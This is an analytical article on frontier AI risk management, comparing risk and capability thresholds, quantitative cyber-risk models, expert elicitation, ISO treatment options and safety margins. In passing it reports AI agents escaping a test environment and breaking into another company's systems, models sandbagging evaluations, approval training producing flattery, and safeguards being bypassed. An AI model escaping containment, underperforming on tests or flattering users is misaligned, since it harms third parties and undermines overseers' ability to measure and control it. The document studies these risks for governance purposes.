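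These percentages are targets for an audit, and Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing safeguards meet them. The percentages depend on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. At those extremes, the 1.5% would become 7.5% or 0.75%. Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed trigger by the change from models that never completed the attack to models that sometimes do, rather than by the damage estimate.

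### What should trigger action

Under the approach of Campos and colleagues, a developer that can't meet a required KCI threshold must pause development. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a possible system in which regulators would require companies to build risk models under international guidelines and use them to show whether a new AI model respects a set tolerance before it is certified for deployment. Both approaches rely heavily on the risk estimate, which is hard to justify if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five.

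Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a risk threshold refers directly to the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability is only a proxy for them. But they also consider risk thresholds harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely primarily on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

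In Koessler and colleagues' scheme, risk thresholds inform decisions but don't determine them. A company setting a capability threshold should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as several layers of protection. Before a release, it may also compare its risk estimate directly with the risk threshold, as one consideration among several. Exceeding the threshold might oblige the company to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable.

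The developer in the worked example could follow this advice by using its risk model to choose the scores of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the safeguards required at each. When a new AI model was ready, staff would check its score and the bypass rate without re-estimating the chance of an attack. The value of p would still be uncertain, but the company would have dealt with that uncertainty earlier, when there was probably less pressure to produce a convenient answer.

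Koessler and colleagues also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company could use it to ignore any result it disliked. The exception would be safer if the company had to publish the estimate and its reasons for overriding it. Distrust of an estimate also does not by itself justify a laxer threshold, since the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated.

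The industry's main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can use them now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them an "effective compromise" between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Risk thresholds relate most directly to harm, and aviation regulators can set them using accident data and well-understood failures. The Forum argues that frontier AI lacks such data, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model.

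The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless expects risk thresholds to provide a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods become available. It agrees with Koessler and colleagues about what should mainly trigger action today, but they also ask companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, while estimates are still poor. Their position is stronger, because choosing a capability threshold already requires a company to assume something about the risk below it.

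In its 2025 report on risk taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum divides developers' thresholds into two types that apply in sequence. "Enabling capability thresholds" identify abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without more safeguards. "Acceptable training or deployment thresholds" determine whether the developer may go ahead once it has added those safeguards. The division resembles the one between KRIs and KCIs, except that the decision to go ahead also depends on how resilient society is.

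However, its members mostly state their acceptable deployment thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its own "appropriately mitigate" it. A developer can therefore test a model thoroughly and still have no measurable standard for deciding whether to release it. In the worked example, "sufficiently" would mean a bypass rate of at most 10% for one model and at most 2% for its successor, and an auditor could check both.

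The enabling thresholds also depend on judgement. In its report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers describe the help a model gives an attacker with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which have no agreed definition. It advises developers to combine evidence from several tests, since one result is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can still use a risk model by estimating p from all the tests and then calculating the safeguards it needs.

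### What the link adds

Connecting capability thresholds to a risk tolerance gives a developer a reason for choosing one score over another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a company that planned to measure its models' accuracy on public biology tests but didn't state what accuracy would be concerning. If the company had worked backwards from a tolerance, it would have had to name a score.

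The link also lets the developer compare different dangers. Suppose its safeguards against biological misuse also have a 10% bypass rate. If there are 2 attempts a year and the model adds 0.005 to the chance that each one succeeds, the yearly risk is about 0.1%, a tenth of the risk from hacking in the worked example. Judged by bypass rates alone, the developer would seem to be treating both dangers equally. With the yearly risks, it can discuss whether a tenth is strict enough, given how many people each kind of attack could kill.

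Thresholds stated in words are hard to compare, even within one field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that developers' biological thresholds mostly describe, with slight variations, a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat. But each company decides for itself what "significantly" means, so companies with similarly worded thresholds may act at different levels of risk.

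The companies' hacking thresholds measure different things. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's "high" threshold describes what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. They also report that Anthropic dropped hacking as a category from its policy in February 2026, having said in an earlier version that the exact threshold was not yet clear. A shared risk model would let outsiders convert the remaining thresholds to the same unit.

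So far, however, Anterola and colleagues have made this translation only for hacking. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number. For automated AI research, they based their threshold on how fast AI is progressing, because the danger isn't tied to one route to harm. Developers cannot yet compare all three risks in a common unit, though that is still a goal.

### What capability tests miss

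The risk from a model can change while its test scores stay the same, because risk also depends on attackers and society's defences. If the number of attempts in the worked example rose from 50 to 250 a year, the yearly risk would increase from 1% to 4.9% with the same model and safeguards. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor external KRIs as well, such as how much criminals use language models and what new tools they connect to the models. Koessler and colleagues add that a capability threshold can be too strict for the same reason, if few attackers have access to the model or society has improved its defences.

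Testing capabilities one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a capability may pose little concern by itself but become a problem when combined with another. For example, a model that is only moderately good at finding software flaws and at writing deceptive emails might still be able to complete an attack that requires both.

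Some harms don't depend on attackers. No criminal was using OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. If A counts only attempts by malicious people, it was zero, so the formula would have given a risk of zero. A test of hacking skill would have shown that the agents could break into another company's systems, but not that they were inclined to.

For accidents of this kind, a developer needs indicators of what its models tend to do, such as how often agents try to leave their test environment. It could reuse the formula by letting A stand for the number of test runs, j for the share of runs in which an agent escapes, and p for the chance that an escaped agent causes the harm. With 20,000 runs a year and a tolerance of 1%, j·p could be at most about 1 in 2 million. Even that figure assumes that the agents act independently, which OpenAI's agents did not.

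## Estimating risk well enough to compare it with the tolerance

A limit of one harmful escape in 2 million test runs is of little use unless the developer can estimate how often such escapes happen. Test scores don't provide that estimate, and there are too few recorded escapes to calculate a rate directly. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries faced a similar difficulty in the mid-twentieth century. They broke a disaster nobody had seen into smaller events they knew something about, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of this approach on a complex engineered system.

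### Trees, experts and simulation

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" if all must occur or "or" if any one is enough. For example, a criminal group might get unrestricted use of a model by stealing it or by bypassing its safeguards. If the yearly chances are 2% and 10%, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.02 + 0.10 − (0.02 × 0.10), or 11.8%.

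An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches wherever a defence could hold or fail. Once the group has the model, it has to break into a company's network, spread through it and disable the backups. If each step has a 50% chance of success and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If all three steps depend on the same skill, so that a group able to do one can do them all, the attack succeeds 50% of the time.

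According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that the quantities they combine are independent, although a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the links between quantities takes a lot of work, because five quantities have 10 possible pairwise links and ten have 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it, makes such links explicit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses a network that includes both attackers' abilities and defenders' measures to estimate whether a threat crosses a set limit. A standard network has no loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

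Analysts often have to get the missing probabilities from experts. Under the IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first works alone to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons, and each makes a final estimate alone.

Analysts combine uncertain estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each quantity from its range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the risk. Suppose the risk is the product of three quantities, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. If all three estimates were three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low, but that is unlikely if the errors are independent. With independent, lognormal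 errors, the result has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 6.7 of the truth. If the same mistake affects all three estimates equally, that factor rises to 27.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses expert elicitation and Monte Carlo simulation to model the risk of AI-assisted hacking. SaferAI led the team, and some later papers cite the report under the name of another member, Steve Barrett. An earlier study by some of the same people, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark to one step of an attack. The new report covers nine complete attacks and follows the procedure in its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

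The team described each possible attack by its attacker, target and method. Attackers ranged from amateurs to the most capable states, and the targets came from American and British lists of critical infrastructure. With help from four cybersecurity experts, the team kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and different from one another. It also excluded any in which it didn't expect AI to help attackers noticeably, so the nine remaining scenarios can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

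For each scenario, the team multiplied the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and linked the steps in a Bayesian network. It chose this method over attack trees, the cybersecurity counterpart of fault and event trees, partly because there is little data on particular networks. It then used security companies' reports, government data and past cases to estimate the risk when attackers have no useful AI. The table gives this baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment.

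| Quantity | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups, of about ten people each | 10 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Average damage per successful attack | About $0.8 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $102 million |

To add the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen hacking tests and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty and picked five. For each step with less than an 85% chance of success without AI, it asked how likely attackers would be to succeed if they had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. It asked similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

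Some of the pairings are weak. For example, no available test measured skill at negotiating a ransom, so the team used Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates, and nine accepted. These nine worked only on the small-firm ransomware model, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, led the discussion between the two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

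The team then compared the baseline with the best AI of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and with a hypothetical AI that solved the hardest tasks in both. The best existing AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for email fraud by amateurs. It lowered expected damage for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI reduces risk.

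Murray and colleagues published full ranges only for the small-firm ransomware model, and only from the simulated experts.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, best AI of 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group in a year, best AI of 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Yearly damage, best AI of 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
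| Yearly damage, AI that solves the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI of 2025, the upper estimate of yearly damage is about 200 times the lower one. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline. This doesn't mean AI had no effect, because the baseline comes from a single multiplication, and the team measured AI's effect by comparing averages, which depend heavily on the small chance of very large losses.

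The human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. The simulated estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Eight of the nine models therefore rely on a method that produced lower estimates than people did in the only case where the team could compare the two. The human estimates may also have been wrong, since they came from a small group of volunteers and nobody could check them against real attacks.

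Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, though they think the models can help set priorities. Even if the numbers were precise, a developer would have to convert them before comparing them with its tolerance. The team assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates are of risk before safeguards. The estimates also include all attackers in a scenario, whichever company's AI they use. Finally, they are averages of yearly damage, whereas the tolerance in the worked cyber example limited the chance of a single attack costing $500 million. The team recognises that decision-makers may prefer a probability of that kind to an average.

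### Covering the dangers that nobody picked

A study of nine scenarios leaves out the risk from every other kind of attack. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to search for hazards more systematically. As Jackson and colleagues describe the procedure, assessors go through a list of an AI system's features, grouped by what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask whether a lack of it would prevent harm, how it interacts with other features, and what could go wrong if the system were good or bad at it. Asking what happens when a system is bad at something helps find accidents that a test of dangerous skills would miss, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records by mistake.

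The assessors then trace paths forwards from each feature to possible harms, and backwards from each harm to the features that could cause it. They rate the risks on standard scales, record their assumptions and uncertainties, and summarise the results in a report card. Each risk gets a band rather than a single probability. This avoids false precision when the evidence is thin, but a developer can compare a band with a numerical tolerance only if the band's limits are defined numerically.

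Researchers have made fewer attempts to quantify other dangers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cites Righetti (2025), who used historical studies, expert elicitation and forecasting to turn AI test results into probabilities and damage estimates for bioterrorism.

Jackson and colleagues' report of September 2026 draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray is one of the report's three lead authors, so it isn't an entirely independent assessment of SaferAI's method. Participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they include only some of the ways harm could happen.

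A lower bound on risk can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that an AI model is safe enough. If a developer's tolerance is 1% and a partial risk model gives an estimate of 2%, the developer has a good reason to stop. If the estimate is 0.5%, the missing scenarios could still take the total above 1%. The risk budget described earlier reserved a share for unidentified causes, but how well this addresses the problem depends on how well someone can guess the size of that share.

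The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions, as climate science does. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard first, a developer can be more confident in choosing that safeguard. But the developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the remaining risk is below the limit.

### No accident record

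An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but AI has not yet caused the catastrophes that frontier developers worry about most. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can fully validate a model of such events before they happen, yet the model's purpose is to prevent them. The lack of data is worst for loss of control, which has no close historical parallel and no shared catalogue of the steps involved, like the one that exists for hacking.

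A clean test record is also only limited evidence that the risk is low. If n independent test runs produce no harmful escape, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate below 1 in 2 million, a developer would need about 6 million runs without a harmful escape. At 20,000 runs a year, that would take 300 years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

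A developer can still test parts of a risk model even when it can't test the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest using experiments that measure how much a model helps novice hackers. They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing each input to see how much the result changes. If halving an input barely changes the total risk, an error in that input matters less. The Hugging Face break-in is one well-documented case of agents getting out of a test environment. A developer could use it to check which steps its risk model had missed, though one case can't establish a rate. For loss of control, these methods can show where more evidence is needed, but they can't yet show that a developer is within a strict tolerance.

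### False precision

A figure such as 0.84% can look like a measurement even when it is mostly opinion. Adding detail to a risk model can make this worse, and some workshop participants warned that a complicated model built on poor data may give a false sense of accuracy. A developer could also use such a figure to end an argument that the evidence hasn't settled.

The main reply is that thresholds stated in words depend on the same guesses but leave them implicit. SaferAI makes this case in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* with an imagined conversation. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a certain scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% and considers this acceptable, because not developing AI seems at least as risky. Their apparent disagreement about a capability threshold is really about how likely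 the disaster is and how much risk is acceptable.

This argument shows that a capability threshold permits some amount of risk, whether or not anyone has calculated it, but not that the calculation will be accurate. A cautious developer might set a low threshold because it has no idea of the probability, and a made-up estimate wouldn't improve that decision. A numerical estimate is useful because critics can challenge particular assumptions behind it, such as the number of criminal groups, whereas a claim that safeguards are "appropriate" gives them little to challenge.

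SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. Early risk estimates were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods, respond to outside criticism and learn more about how reactors fail. AI developers may find it harder to repeat this process, because a reactor can run for decades with much the same design, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

A developer can avoid much of the false precision by publishing a range instead of a single figure, but it then has to say which part of the range must be within the tolerance. Under a limit of $500 million a year for small-firm ransomware, the most likely estimate of $103 million would pass and the 95th percentile of $1.7 billion would fail. If the developer decided which estimate to use after seeing the results, it could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted.

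### Experts who disagree

The same problem arises when a developer combines experts' answers. If eight experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a ninth puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% but the average is 1.2%. A developer with a tolerance of 1% would be within its limit if it used the median and over it if it used the average. The average takes into account the possibility that the ninth expert is right, whereas the median would be 0.1% whatever that expert answered. Murray and colleagues let every expert contribute equally to the final distribution, so one person with very high estimates can raise the average considerably.

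Experts' stated confidence may not help much in deciding whom to believe. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline.

Breaking the risk into parts at least shows where people disagree. In the ransomware study, the experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Even so, this difference suggests that better police intelligence about criminal groups might reduce the uncertainty more than another hacking test would.

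### Models that behave differently when tested

Any of these calculations can start from a test score that is too low. A model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging), or the testers may fail to find the best way to use the model. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, but developers often treat it as an upper bound.

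A risk model can allow for this by treating the true ability as uncertain, as Murray and colleagues' model can. In the worked cyber example, an AI model that scored 50% posed a 1% yearly risk, while one that scored 80% would have posed a 4.9% risk with the same safeguards. If there were a 20% chance that the true ability of a model scoring 50% matched that of the model scoring 80%, its risk would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4.9%, or about 1.8%, which exceeds the 1% tolerance.

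The 20% is another guess, and it probably should rise as models become better at recognising tests. Jackson and colleagues see a related danger in using language models as simulated experts, because the same kind of system that poses the risk would then be estimating it. They don't rule out the practice, but they want human oversight and checks against other evidence.

### MIRI's call to publish numbers

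Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. MIRI published it as their own view, not the whole organisation's. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for estimating probabilities.

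Collman and colleagues' main criticism is that developers list the dangers they can foresee, set thresholds for those, and then act as if the rest of the risk were negligible. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving persuasion out, though an estimate showing that the risk is small could.

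They also object to wording that turns a developer's belief into a fact. A statement that certain safeguards are appropriate for a model should, in their view, say that the developer believes they are appropriate. This may sound pedantic, but the first version leaves no room for a test that missed something. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish:

- an estimate of the total risk, including the risk from unknown causes
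- an estimate of how reliable the safeguards are
- the chances that a test raises a false alarm or misses a real danger, and the balance the developer accepts between them
- the residual risk the developer will accept
- an explanation of how it reached each number.

They would also accept private disclosure to auditors and regulators, provided these had the skill to spot weaknesses and the power to halt dangerous work. They answer the objection that critics would call any published number wrong by saying that this is partly "the whole point". Developers who understand little should publish a wide range.

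The word "confidence" is disputable, because a company that publishes no number may be as uncertain as its critics. But a company that releases a model after checking a short list of dangers has judged the unlisted dangers acceptable, even if it never wrote that down. This is the critique's strongest point, and it doesn't depend on the claim that an extinction-level disaster is very likely.

Some details of the critique are out of date because developers have since revised their frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the version the critique discusses, and in 2026 it began another rewrite. The general complaint is less dated, since developers still scored poorly on risk tolerance in the 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks.

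SaferAI and the MIRI critics want similar numbers published but expect different results. SaferAI hopes that estimates will improve and help developers set better thresholds, while Collman and colleagues predict that honest estimates would show that developers shouldn't continue. They also argue that competition and the need for investment give companies strong reasons not to make honest estimates. If they are right, few companies will publish them voluntarily.

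### How long an estimate stays valid

A developer that publishes a good risk estimate still has to decide when to replace it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how long a human expert would take to do the hacking tasks that AI can complete. It first estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months.

| Time since the estimate | Growth if tasks double every 8 months | Growth if they double every 4.7 months |
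|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

Risk may grow faster or more slowly than task length, so a developer can't simply multiply its risk estimate by these figures. But they do show how quickly the evidence behind an estimate can become outdated. A developer that allowed for one doubling of task length between reviews would have planned a review every 8 months, and would now need one every 4.7 months. If it reviewed yearly, by the end of the year it would be relying on an estimate made when AI could complete tasks only about a sixth as long.

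An estimate can also go out of date while it is being made. Murray and colleagues say a full round of expert elicitation takes weeks or months. At the faster rate, task length would grow by about a third during a two-month study.

Their method avoids some of this delay because it links risk to test scores in advance, so a developer can look up the risk for a new model's score without asking the experts again. But this works only while more capable models still score higher on the tests. The best Cybench score in the study was 55%, but the top models of 2026 score near the maximum. A developer that relied on Cybench would now need harder tests and a new set of expert estimates.

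Some inputs change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Murray and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

The workshop participants didn't agree on how often developers should update their risk models, but they generally thought that developers should do so when the evidence changes, not only on a schedule. Jackson and colleagues give examples of what could trigger an update: a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or the failure of an important assumption. To notice that an assumption has failed, a developer needs a record of every assumption, the evidence for it, and the developer's confidence in it.

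Triggers work only if somebody notices them, so a fixed maximum interval between reviews is still useful. The developer could base that interval on the latest doubling time and hold the review earlier if a trigger occurs. If it misses the deadline, it should stop citing the old estimate as evidence that the model's risk is within tolerance.

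## Treating the risk and deciding whether the remainder is acceptable

When a developer's risk estimate exceeds its tolerance, the developer has to change the model, the safeguards or its plans. ISO's treatment options are meant for this, but ISO wrote its guideline for managing risks "faced by organizations", so some of the options protect the developer and do nothing for the people its model might harm.

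### ISO's options on a frontier model

The table applies the seven options to a model that is good at hacking.

| Option | What the developer could do | Effect on the risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Not train or release the model, or stop a test | Ends the risk from that activity |
| Remove the source | Leave hacking material out of the training data | Lowers it, if the model can't regain the skill |
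| Change the likelihood | Train the model to refuse, filter its answers, vet customers | Lowers it until attackers find a way round |
| Change the consequences | Give software makers early access so that they can fix flaws first | Lowers the damage from an attack |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance, or make customers pay for misuse | None directly |
| Retain the risk | Release the model and accept what remains | None |
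| Take more risk for an opportunity | Release sooner or more widely | Raises it |

Removing the risk source is hard because the dangerous skill is often the useful one. For example, a model that can't find flaws in software can't help people repair them. Filtering the training data also works unevenly. In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that it can leave a model durably ignorant of complex scientific and engineering subjects, but that it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If that holds generally, filtering may help more against biological weapons than against an agent's tendency to leave its test environment.

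Early access for software makers is an example of staged release, which Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in AI risk management standards. Early access helps only if the makers fix the flaws in their software and their customers install the patches before attackers get a similar model.

Treatment can also create new risks, as ISO points out in its vocabulary. For example, training a model on people's approval is a standard way to improve its behaviour, but it can teach the model to flatter users rather than tell them the truth. Early access gives more organisations a powerful hacking tool that thieves could steal from them. A developer should therefore reassess every risk after a treatment, including those the treatment was not meant to change.

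### Why sharing and retaining don't protect third parties

ISO defines risk sharing as an "agreed distribution" of risk with other parties, for instance through insurance, but the victims of a cyberattack have not agreed to bear any of it. In the earlier example, a company worth $50 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Without insurance, the victims could recover at most 10% of their losses, even if the courts took everything the company owned. With $20 billion of insurance, they could recover up to 14%, but the yearly chance of the catastrophe would still be 1%, and no payment could compensate the people who died.

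Insurance might reduce the risk indirectly. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be about $200 million a year, so safeguards that halved the chance of a catastrophe would save the company $100 million a year. But the insurer would lower the premium only if it could tell that the chance had halved, which is the estimation problem again. The insurer's loss would also be capped at $20 billion, so it would have little reason to care whether a catastrophe cost $100 billion or $500 billion.

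*Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, an account of the information security standard ISO/IEC 27005, notes that an organisation can share responsibility for managing a risk but normally can't share liability for its impact. A contract between a developer and a firm that sells hospital software may settle which of them pays after an accident. It protects patients only if it also makes one of the firms do something that reduces the risk, such as checking the model's answers.

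Retaining a risk means accepting the possible gain or the burden of loss from it, as a shopkeeper does by not insuring a window. When a frontier developer retains a risk, it keeps the gain, but much of the loss would fall on others. ISO asks for an "informed decision" to retain a risk, but in this case only the developer is informed.

Retention can't be ruled out, though, because every release leaves some risk. ISO gives "retained risk" as another name for residual risk. Retaining risk can be defensible if it stays within a limit that has a better claim to legitimacy than the developer's own willingness to go ahead.

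### Design first, then guards, then information

ISO 31000 has no ranking of its options by how well they protect people. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the document usually called Guide 51, sets an order of priority for reducing risk:

1. inherently safe design, which removes hazards or reduces risks by changing the product itself
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for users.

Design comes first, then guards, then warnings, because a measure built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may ignore instructions. A manufacturer must use guards where design can't reasonably reduce the risk enough, and may need extra equipment such as an emergency stop. It can't use a warning to replace any of these measures.

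Choosing a frontier model's training data is the closest equivalent to safe design. Filters, monitors and isolated test environments are guards, and usage policies and published descriptions of a model are information. Training a model to refuse is harder to classify because it changes the product but can be as fragile as a guard. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition in which participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. They also report that "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but that determined users can restore it by prompting or retraining the model.

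A developer that applied Guide 51's order of measures mechanically might trust refusal training more than a physically disconnected network, because refusal training counts as design and the disconnection counts as a guard. It would do better to follow the reasoning behind the order and rank each measure by how long it is likely to hold against someone trying to defeat it.

Information should rank last among risk treatments, even more clearly for frontier AI than for consumer products, because a warning may help a careful customer but won't deter a criminal. Information can still help firms that build on the model, if the developer supplies it. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found limitations and evaluation were among the sections developers most often left blank in their model documentation.

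### From inherent to residual risk

Guide 51 and ISO 31000 use the same loop of assessing, treating and reassessing a risk. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2025 that Microsoft compared risk before and after safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but few other developers made this distinction. The first assessment shows which safeguards the model needs, and the second shows whether they are good enough.

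The model that scored 80% in the earlier cyber example can go through this loop. Criminals make 50 attempts a year, the model adds 0.01 to the chance that each unblocked attempt succeeds, and the limit is a yearly risk of 1%. To allow for estimates that are five times too low, the developer will go ahead only if the estimated risk is 0.2% or less. These figures exclude theft.

| Measure added | Estimated yearly risk | Decision |
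|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | Treat |
| Refusal training and filters, which let through 10% of attempts | 4.9% | Treat again |
| Monitoring and account bans, which cut this to 2% | 1.0% | Treat again, because there is no margin for error |
| Vetting of customers, which cuts attempts from 50 to 10 a year | 0.2% | Release to vetted customers only |

The developer has to restrict the release because the last measure works only while the restriction stays in place. The same measures would not be enough for a model that scored 95% and added 0.05 to each attempt's chance of success. Its estimated risk would still be 1.0%, so the developer would have to find another safeguard or withhold the model. The 0.2% estimate could be too low, since the people who get through vetting may be the most skilled attackers.

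Some developers justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its usefulness depends on how well the developer knows the dangers. In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. ISO/IEC advise against the word "safe" where it adds no information, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Following this advice, a developer could publish "estimated yearly risk of 0.2%, for vetted customers" instead of calling the model safe.

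The residual risk also changes after the decision. ASSP's *Three Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks* (2019), a guide for safety professionals, warns that treatments may not work as designed and can become less effective without monitoring and maintenance. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise the importance of continuously assessing their safeguards. In the example, the developer would have to tighten access again if the bypass rate rose from 2% to 4%, because the risk would double to 0.4%.

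### What the safety margin must cover

The factor of five in the example needs a justification. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the EU code, a safety margin should account for changes, uncertainties and limitations in three areas:

- **The source of the risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because someone connects it to better tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, which specialists call under-elicitation.
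- **The safeguards.** Attackers may get round them or switch them off.

A developer could calculate its margin by multiplying separate factors. Suppose it expects the risk to grow by a quarter before the next review, thinks its tests may understate the risk by half, and allows for the bypass rate to double. The combined factor is 1.25 × 2 × 2, or 5. Multiplying the factors is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Listing them separately lets critics dispute each number and shows how the developer could justify a smaller margin. More frequent reviews would reduce the first factor, and independent testers might reduce the second.

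The developer should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If it has already used a pessimistic estimate of the model's ability, it doesn't need a further allowance for under-elicitation. The opposite mistake is more common. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out safety margins altogether.

### When the developer can't take the model back

All of this assumes that the developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model later. A developer that publishes the weights loses both options. As with a stolen copy, anyone with the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. The only remaining measures are those built into the model and those that other people take, such as fixing vulnerable software. Of the measures built into the model, careful selection of training data currently looks the most durable.

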